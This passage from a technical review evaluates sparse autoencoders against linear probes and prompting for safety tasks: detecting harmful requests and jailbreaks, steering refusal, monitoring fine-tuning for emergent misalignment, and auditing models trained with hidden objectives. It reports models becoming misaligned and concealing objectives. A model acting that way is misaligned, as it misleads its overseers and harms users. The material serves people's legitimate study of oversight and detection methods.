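The measured benefit can be small. Wang and colleagues saw a clear benefit only at the deepest layer they tested. In their earlier study of pruned models, Gupte and colleagues compared SAEs on attention outputs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B after removing half the model's weights. On a score for how well each SAE preserved the model's predictions, where higher is better, the original SAE got 0.852 and a newly trained one got 0.824. A new SAE can therefore take a lot of compute to train and still fit no better, though this result doesn't show that retraining is harmful, because the original may have had better training.

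In the same study, pruning a quarter of the SAE's own weights lowered the score to 0.821, and pruning half lowered it to 0.775. Pruning can make an SAE smaller, but these results give no reason to expect a better fit.

### Crosscoders for comparing two models

If the aim is to find what fine-tuning changed, a new SAE on the tuned model alone is not enough, because it doesn't show which latents the original model also had. A crosscoder trained on both models can. Its encoder reads the two models' activations on the same token and produces one set of latent values f. Each latent j has two decoder directions, one for each model:

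x̂_base = Σ f_j d_j^base + b^base

x̂_chat = Σ f_j d_j^chat + b^chat

If a concept exists only in the chat model, its base direction should shrink to zero. Researchers therefore sort latents by the relative length of the two directions:

Δ_j = ½ (1 + (‖d_j^chat‖ − ‖d_j^base‖) / max(‖d_j^chat‖, ‖d_j^base‖))

A value of 1 means the latent writes only to the chat model, 0 means only to the base model, and 0.5 means equally to both. Minder and colleagues label latents above 0.9 "chat-only" and those between 0.4 and 0.6 "shared".

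The original crosscoder used an L1 penalty, λ Σ f_j (‖d_j^base‖ + ‖d_j^chat‖), which can create false chat-only latents in two ways. One is "complete shrinkage", where the penalty reduces a weak base direction to zero. For a single concept, minimizing error plus penalty reduces its strength in each model by λ/2. With λ = 1, a concept with strength 10 in the chat model and 0.5 in the base model is reduced to 9.5 and 0, so it looks chat-only even though the base model also represents it.

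In "latent decoupling", the crosscoder represents a concept shared by the two models with a separate latent for each. Suppose the concept has strength 10 in both models. One shared latent with two directions of length 1 incurs a penalty of 10 × (1 + 1) = 20. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent together incur a penalty of 10 + 10 = 20, so the penalty does not favor the shared latent. Minder and colleagues found such pairs in practice, with identical directions.

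The proposed remedy is BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents and doesn't penalize the length of the directions. Without that penalty, a weak base direction can survive. A separate pair of latents also counts twice toward the limit, while a shared latent counts once.

They also devised a check called latent scaling. It finds the multiple β of a latent's chat contribution that best fits the base model's activations, fits another β to the chat model's activations, and divides the base β by the chat β. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it. Repeating the check on the crosscoder's base error reveals shrinkage, while using the base reconstruction reveals decoupling.

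Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, each with an L0 of 100. Most of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents failed the check, while most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents passed.

To test whether the latents mattered, the researchers added the latents' chat contributions to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest Δ and split them in half. Near the start of the answers, adding the half with the higher Δ closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's real predictions, while adding the other half closed 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, ranking by Δ did not find the important latents, but ranking by latent scaling did.

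Some of the chat-only latents concern refusal. One responds to requests for harmful instructions, and another responds to stereotypes but is inactive on a question about building a bomb, so a team looking for refusal would need both. Finding no such latent would not prove that nothing changed, because over full answers the crosscoder's error term accounted for slightly more of the chat model's behaviour than its reconstruction did. The method also can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that the chat model uses in new situations.

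Gemma Scope 2 includes crosscoders, but they span the layers of one model, so a team comparing two models has to train its own. Training requires activations from both models, and the crosscoder has roughly twice as many weights as an SAE of the same width. Using it also requires running both models, so it suits audits better than live monitoring.

### Choosing a remedy

Each remedy needs a comparison with the unadapted SAE on text that played no part in the adaptation. If the first remedy in a row fails, the second is the next to try:

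| Measured failure | Remedy | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| L0 changed and activation lengths differ by a steady factor | Rescale the biases and thresholds; then fine-tune | L0, content FVU, detection cutoffs |
| Good reconstruction, but one detector raises too many false alarms | Set a new cutoff; then choose another latent | False alarms and missed cases on new text |
| Both models score badly on the new text | Add a second SAE for the error; then fine-tune on that text | Content FVU on old and new text, labels of added or changed latents |
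| Only the tuned model scores badly | Fine-tune on its activations; then train a new SAE | Content FVU, delta loss, and all label, ablation and steering tests for the latents in use |
| FVU close to the control, delta loss high | Fine-tune briefly with the combined loss; then try another layer | Delta loss, content FVU, ablation and steering |
| Reconstruction restored, but single latents detect less well | Combine several latents; then train a new SAE | Near misses and missed cases, compared with a classifier on all latents |
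| No SAE for the target, but one for a related model | Map the SAE and continue training; then train from scratch | Everything, as for a new SAE |
| Both models fit, but `missed` is near 1 | Train a BatchTopK crosscoder | Latent scaling, then the effect of adding the chat-only latents |

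## Using SAE latents in a safety task, and testing them against simpler methods

An SAE can fit its target model well and still be the wrong tool, because simpler methods work on the same model without one. A linear probe can detect harmful requests, an instruction in the prompt can change the model's behavior, and a text search can find odd training examples. SAEs have mostly performed worse than such methods when researchers knew in advance what they were looking for. Their better results come from open-ended searches, where researchers didn't know what they would find.

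### Detection

To build a detector from latents, a researcher needs labelled examples and a rule for choosing the latents. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used this procedure:

1. Run the model on each text and take the activation at the last token.
2. Encode it with the SAE.
3. For each latent, compute its average value on the positive training examples and on the negative ones. Keep the k latents with the largest absolute difference.
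4. Train a logistic regression on those k values.

The detectors used k = 16 for readability and k = 128 for accuracy. The baselines worked on the raw activations and included logistic regression, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. Each baseline had ten settings to choose from.

The researchers compared two toolkits, one with only the baselines and one that also included SAE probes. For each dataset, they picked the method in each toolkit with the best AUROC on validation data, then scored it on test data. This avoids the easy mistake of picking the method on test data, which inflates the winner's score. Suppose 20 SAE probes all have a true AUROC of 0.90, and chance moves each test score by about 0.02 in either direction. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 0.94, so someone who picks the winner on test data will think it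 beats a baseline whose true AUROC is 0.92.

The study covered 113 classification tasks, which SAEBench later adopted as its sae-probes test. The main experiments used Gemma 2 9B and the Gemma Scope SAEs trained on it. An SAE probe had the best validation score in 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAE probes to the available methods slightly lowered the average test score.

Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to do better under harder conditions, since a detector that uses a few meaningful latents should overfit less. They reduced the training set to as few as two examples and varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. Neither change gave SAEs an average advantage. They also flipped up to half of the training labels. This made the validation labels wrong too, so they compared logistic regression directly with a single SAE probe, and the SAE probe did worse on average.

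SAE probes also tended to generalise worse to changed text. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but only 0.64 when the sentences were in French. It activated strongly on the English phrase but did not activate on the French one. A latent for harmful requests could similarly miss requests in other languages.

An earlier study by Anthropic researchers had found a slight advantage for SAEs on one dataset about misuse of biology. It took each latent's maximum over all the tokens in a prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then added a baseline that can also draw on the whole prompt:

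score = Σ_t a_t (v · x_t), where a = softmax(q · x_1, ..., q · x_T)

Here x_t is the activation at token t. The learned vector q sets the weight of each token, and the learned vector v is used to classify. Adding this baseline lowered the SAE win rate to 8.7%. Much of the SAE's apparent advantage had come from giving it more tokens.

On choosing an SAE, the study also found that width mattered little, while a higher L0 gave better detectors. This agrees with the evidence that many released SAEs are too sparse. Across eight SAE designs published in 2023 and 2024, newer ones did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. The post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* therefore warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to usefulness on a task.

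### Detecting harmful intent

In a March 2025 Google DeepMind report, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues worked on a task closer to real safety monitoring. They tried to detect harmful requests in prompts to Gemma 2 9B IT, whether or not the model refused them. Their training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a set of test prompts, with ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset.

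Many of the examples were deliberately misleading. The team hid some harmful requests inside jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. It also made some harmful-looking prompts innocent, for instance by asking only how many words the text contained. The shifted test set had 3,850 examples from other datasets, with jailbreaks and innocent rewrites that did not appear in training.

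A linear probe on layer 20 had an AUROC of 1.0 on validation data and above 0.999 on the shifted set. The best single latent could not fit the training set. A probe on about 20 latents fitted it and did well on new examples of the same kind, but was distinctly worse on the shifted set, the opposite of what the team had expected.

One possible reason was that the original Gemma Scope SAEs for this model were not trained on its answers. The team therefore fine-tuned SAEs on conversations that included these answers, which closed about half the gap to the linear probe. Training SAEs on chats from scratch worked about as well. Re-initialising some latents or adding the probe's own prompts to the training data made no clear difference. The team recommended taking an SAE trained on ordinary text and fine-tuning it on some chat data. McDougall and colleagues later used this method to make the instruction-tuned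 SAEs in Gemma Scope 2.

Some of the remaining gap comes from information that the SAE leaves in its error term. Probes trained on reconstructions from the original SAEs lost only 0.002 in performance on ordinary test data, but 0.048 on the shifted set. With fine-tuned SAEs, the loss on the shifted set was 0.039. A team that tests only on ordinary data could easily miss this loss.

Smith and colleagues were unsure how far their result generalises. The model may not represent harmful intent as one concept, in which case even a perfect SAE would have no single latent for it. Or the model may represent it as one concept that the SAE failed to learn. Either way, the probe found a usable direction that the SAE didn't. Smith and colleagues also cite work by Apollo Research on detecting deception, where linear probes again beat SAE probes.

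### Toxicity detection in Qwen-Scope

The toxicity classifier in *Qwen-Scope* looks like evidence on the other side. It needs no trained classifier at all. For each latent f, the team computed how much more often it is active somewhere in a toxic text than in a clean one:

Δ_f = P(f active | toxic) − P(f active | clean)

The team kept the few latents with the largest Δ and flagged any text that activated at least one of them. For English, the best layers had F1 scores above 0.90 in both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, using SAEs trained on the base versions of those models. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall (the share of toxic texts caught).

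Half the test texts were toxic, so a rule that flags everything would have an F1 of 0.67. Precision would be much lower in ordinary use, where toxic text is rare. False alarms also add up across latents when a text is flagged because any one of them is active. If ten latents each respond independently to 1% of clean texts, this rule flags 9.6% of those texts.

Most importantly, the toxicity experiments did not compare the latents with a linear probe or any other classifier trained on the same data. The Qwen team argues that latents need few labels, because choosing them with a tenth of the data preserved about 99% of performance. This favours SAEs only if probes need more labels, and Kantamneni and colleagues found no average advantage for SAEs at any training size they tried. The experiments show that an SAE can make a decent toxicity filter, but not that it is preferable to a probe.

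The latents do have two practical advantages. First, those chosen on English text also worked well in Russian and French, though less well in Arabic, Chinese and Amharic. Second, a reviewer can trace each alarm to a latent and a token, which is harder with a probe's single score. Such tracing is useful only if the latent's label is right. In the study of 113 tasks, one latent identified Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

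### Steering

The obvious baseline for steering is to ask for the behaviour in the prompt. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning, SAEs and several other ways of changing activations on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each layer they tested, they took 500 concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope latents and used each method to bring a given concept into answers to unrelated instructions. The SAEs for the 2B model were trained on its base version.

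A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept (c), followed the instruction (i) and read fluently (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

S = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

If any rating is 0, the overall score is 0. An answer that expresses the concept strongly but is otherwise mediocre, with ratings of 2, 1 and 1, gets 1.2. An answer that expresses it less strongly but is otherwise good, with ratings of 1, 2 and 2, gets 1.5. The score therefore rewards steering that leaves the rest of the answer intact.

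Prompting was the best method for steering, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs did worse than the difference in means, the same calculation that gives a refusal direction, at both adding and detecting concepts. The supervised methods had an advantage because they learned from 144 generated examples per concept, while the SAE had only a latent whose label matched the concept. If that label was wrong, the latent steered the model towards something else.

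In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested whether better labels would help. They collected posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They measured how many of a post's tokens activated each latent, and matched latents to the tags those latents predicted best. After dropping rare tags and latents that seemed unlikely to steer well, they kept the 50 best pairs for each site. They tried 20 steering strengths for each pair, using some instructions to choose the strength and others to score it.

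On several sites, the selected latents scored about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. They scored worse than prompting overall but nearly as well on the concept rating alone, so the latents generally did cause the topics in their new labels. Selecting latents only by the posts they responded to worked almost as well as also measuring their effect on the output. High sparsity made little difference.

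Parity with LoRA is less certain than it sounds, because Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from the original benchmark and did not rerun the method on their own topics. Those topics were probably easier, since prompting scored higher on them than on the Neuronpedia labels, so LoRA might have scored higher too. The study also picked the best-matched pairs out of many. Its results show that some latents steer well, but a safety team usually needs a particular concept, such as refusal, and has to use whatever latent the SAE has for it.

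The two papers also differ on how the original benchmark set the steering strength. Jørgensen and Hansen write that it used one value for all latents. But Wu and colleagues describe sampling ten instructions for each concept and using half of them to choose the strength, which suggests they tuned it for each concept. If so, the improvement comes more from the choice of latents, labels and topics than from the tuning.

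SAEs have done better in a few narrow tests. Karvonen and colleagues reported in 2024 that ablating latents beat the baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text) when labelled data was scarce. Regular expressions are a simple concept that an SAE can capture easily. Safety researchers are more interested in removing knowledge about bioweapons, and Farrell and colleagues found that suppressing related latents did this less well than the baselines. *Qwen-Scope* gives only single examples of steering and does not compare them with an instruction such as "answer only in English".

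### Side effects of steering

Steering usually adds the same direction at every token, even where the concept is irrelevant. It also affects other concepts, because directions in the residual stream overlap. Adding 300 units along one direction also adds 30 units along any direction that has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with it. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with latents "controlled damage" and think it makes the model less useful in production. Several steering methods that don't use SAEs also reduce the model's general ability.

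Ratings of fluency and instruction-following catch broken answers, but they can miss a drop in arithmetic or factual accuracy. To compare methods more fairly, the researcher first adjusts each one until it has the same effect, for example until the model refuses 90% of a set of harmful requests. The researcher then measures the refusal rate on harmless requests, accuracy on maths and factual questions, and prediction loss on ordinary text. The best method is the one that worsens these results least.

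The comparison should also include prompting, but a jailbreak may override an instruction in the prompt, which gives steering a possible advantage in safety work. A test on ordinary requests won't reveal this advantage, so the comparison needs some jailbreaks that nobody used to tune either method.

### Monitoring a model during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, can make a model give dangerous answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tried to detect it from the activations of four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters during fine-tuning.

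Their method starts with seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. For each trait, they gave the original model system prompts that express it and others that contradict it, and used the difference between the average activations for the two sets as the trait's direction. During fine-tuning, they regularly ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and measured how far its average activation had moved along each direction. A regression model then predicted the share of misaligned answers from these seven measurements. They counted a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) as dangerous if that share was above 6%.

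They fitted the monitor on four fine-tuning datasets and tested it on three others, which gave 468 checkpoints, 217 of them dangerous. An SAE served as one of the baselines:

| Input | Regression | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms on safe ones | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | Random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Seven trait directions | Ridge (linear) | 16.6% | 21.1% | 0.936 |
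| SAE latents | Ridge (linear) | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |

The usual summary of this result, 1.8% against 31.8%, compares different kinds of regression. With ridge regression for both methods, the SAE misses about twice as many dangerous checkpoints as the other, at a similar false alarm rate. Using other kinds of regression did not fix this, and the SAE then missed up to 41.9%. For comparison, seven random directions with a random forest missed 43.9%.

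Even so, we can infer little about released suites from this result. Each SAE had only 256 latents for activations with 3,584 or 4,096 dimensions, so it could reconstruct only a small part of the space. A typical Gemma Scope SAE has at least 16,000 latents. Nghiem and colleagues trained each SAE from scratch in a few seconds, on a small sample of activations from the model before fine-tuning, then applied it to every later checkpoint.

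They also averaged the activations over all 115 prompts before encoding them, which hides latents that respond to only a few prompts. Suppose a latent's input is 20 on one prompt and −1 on the other 114. The latent is active on the first prompt, but its input on the average activation is about −0.8, so ReLU sets it to zero. A better test would encode each prompt separately and then average the latents. Gemma Scope and Llama Scope cover two of the four model families, so other researchers could run this test with much larger dictionaries.

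The trait monitor needs examples of dangerous fine-tuning to learn from. When Nghiem and colleagues left out all the harmful-advice datasets and one about reckless sports, it missed 68% of dangerous checkpoints in the advice data. It also failed on models that were already misaligned at the start. Someone might use an SAE to look for an unexpected change in these cases, but the study did not test SAEs on them.

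### Searching for what nobody has labelled

A probe can only find properties that someone has already labeled, while an SAE gives a researcher thousands of candidate explanations for a difference between two sets of text, including some that nobody would have thought to test.

Smith and colleagues used latents this way to check their harmful-intent data. One of the latents that best separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones seemed to detect question marks. The team looked at the data and found that only the harmless set contained questions. A probe trained on this data could have scored well by recognising questions, so the team corrected this and other differences in format before comparing methods. The SAE therefore contributed to the linear probe's near-perfect score by helping the team clean the data.

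Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar fault in a dataset of human and AI-written text. A latent that mostly detects punctuation separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. They also studied CoLA, a dataset that labels sentences as grammatical or not, and found that a latent for ungrammatical text did not match many of the labels. The majority vote of three language models on 1,000 of the sentences differed from 25% of the labels. On the mislabelled sentences, the single latent was more accurate than logistic regression.

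In both cases, the researchers later found that a probe could have revealed the problem. When they ran the probe for AI text over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text, it responded most to punctuation. This method is a fair baseline for judging discoveries credited to an SAE. But a probe has only one direction, which mixes everything that separates the two sets, whereas an SAE lists several differences separately. Searching with a public SAE suite and its labels may also take less work.

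SAEs can also help find gaps in safety training data. *Qwen-Scope* looked for latents that seemed relevant to safety but were never active on the existing training examples. It then generated new examples from the labels of those latents and kept the examples that activated the latents. Searching for inactive latents in this way can suggest cases that the designers of the existing data had not considered.

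The best-known use of an SAE to find something unexpected in a model is OpenAI's 2025 study of emergent misalignment. The researchers trained an SAE on the base model underlying GPT-4o and used it to compare the model before and after harmful fine-tuning. Several latents became more active, including one for what they called a toxic persona. Steering with this latent could increase or reduce the misaligned behaviour, so the link was causal.

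Once researchers know about such a persona, they can look for it without an SAE. One of Nghiem and colleagues' baselines was a direction for an "evil" persona, computed from contrasting answers. It missed only 3.7% of dangerous checkpoints, although it raised false alarms on 25.5% of safe ones. An SAE may therefore be most useful at the start of an investigation, and a probe once researchers have something to label.

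In Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, four teams tried to discover a hidden objective that other researchers had trained into a model. Three teams succeeded, using SAEs along with other methods such as searching the training data. The fourth team, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, failed. The game shows that SAEs can contribute to an audit but doesn't isolate their contribution. Semantic search, which finds texts by meaning and needs no SAE, was also a good baseline.

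Another method used SAE latents to remove gender bias from a classifier of people's professions, but deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. An SAE's success at a task is weak evidence for using SAEs if nobody has tried a simpler method.

### A comparison protocol

Suppose the refusal team now wants to flag harmful requests to Gemma 3 4B IT, and has to decide between the layer 17 SAE and a probe. It can run the comparison as follows:

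1. Write down the rule for keeping the SAE before looking at any results. For example, adding it must catch at least 2 percentage points more harmful requests on the shifted test set, at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain must be above zero.
2. Collect harmful requests, near misses and ordinary prompts. Put all versions of the same request in the same split, so that no method is tested on a paraphrase of its training data.
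3. Keep some jailbreaks, languages and innocent rewrites out of training. Use some of these for validation and save the others for the shifted test set, since ordinary validation data can't show which method copes best with change.
4. Give every method the same labels, tokens and number of attempts. The choice of SAE width, L0 and k counts towards the SAE's attempts.
5. If anyone finds a fault in the data, correct it for every method and record how they found it.
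6. Choose the settings and cutoffs on validation data, then run the test sets once.

An equal budget might look like this:

| Method | Choices to try | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the last token | 3 layers, 10 penalty strengths | 30 |
| Probe that weights all tokens | 3 layers, 10 penalty strengths | 30 |
| SAE latents, last token or maximum over tokens | 3 SAEs, 5 values of k, 2 ways of combining tokens | 30 |
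| Random directions with matched thresholds | The same choices as for the SAE | 30 |

The random directions control for searching through many latents. The team should also train a probe on the reconstruction and another on the error term, but only for diagnosis.

A detector that combines the SAE with a probe should be compared with a combination of two probes, because combining almost any two detectors can help. Kantamneni and colleagues found no way of adding SAEs that consistently beat combinations of baselines alone. The combined detector also has to meet the same limit on false alarms. If each half has a false alarm rate of 0.1% and the team flags anything that either half flags, the combined rate can reach 0.2%.

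Say the shifted test set has 1,000 harmful requests and 50,000 harmless ones, so the limit allows 50 false alarms. The two probes together catch 900 harmful requests. Replacing one of them with the SAE detector catches 40 requests that the two probes miss, but misses 25 that they catch, for a total of 915. The gain is 1.5 percentage points. Its standard error depends on the requests where the two combinations disagree:

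SE = √(40 + 25 − (40 − 25)² / 1,000) / 1,000 ≈ 0.008

The 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to 3.1 percentage points. The gain is below 2 points and the interval includes zero, so the team follows its rule and uses the probes. An accurate interval would probably be wider, because requests that share a jailbreak tend to succeed or fail together. The team can account for this by resampling requests in groups that share a jailbreak instead of one at a time.

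For steering, the team might keep the SAE only if it matches the refusal rate of both the best prompt and difference-in-means steering on held-out jailbreaks, while losing less accuracy on unrelated questions. The team should try the same number of steering strengths or prompt wordings for each method.

An audit needs a different test, because the auditors don't know what behaviour they are looking for. The team can fine-tune several copies of the model to have hidden behaviours, leave a few unaltered, and give them all to two groups of auditors without saying which are which. Both groups get the same number of hours, the same training data and the same ordinary tools, but only one gets the SAE. A finding counts only if the auditors can confirm it from the model's behaviour, and any behaviour they report in an unaltered copy counts against them. The team would keep the SAE for audits if the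 group using it finds more of the hidden behaviours without making more false reports, even if a probe has already outperformed the same SAE as a detector.
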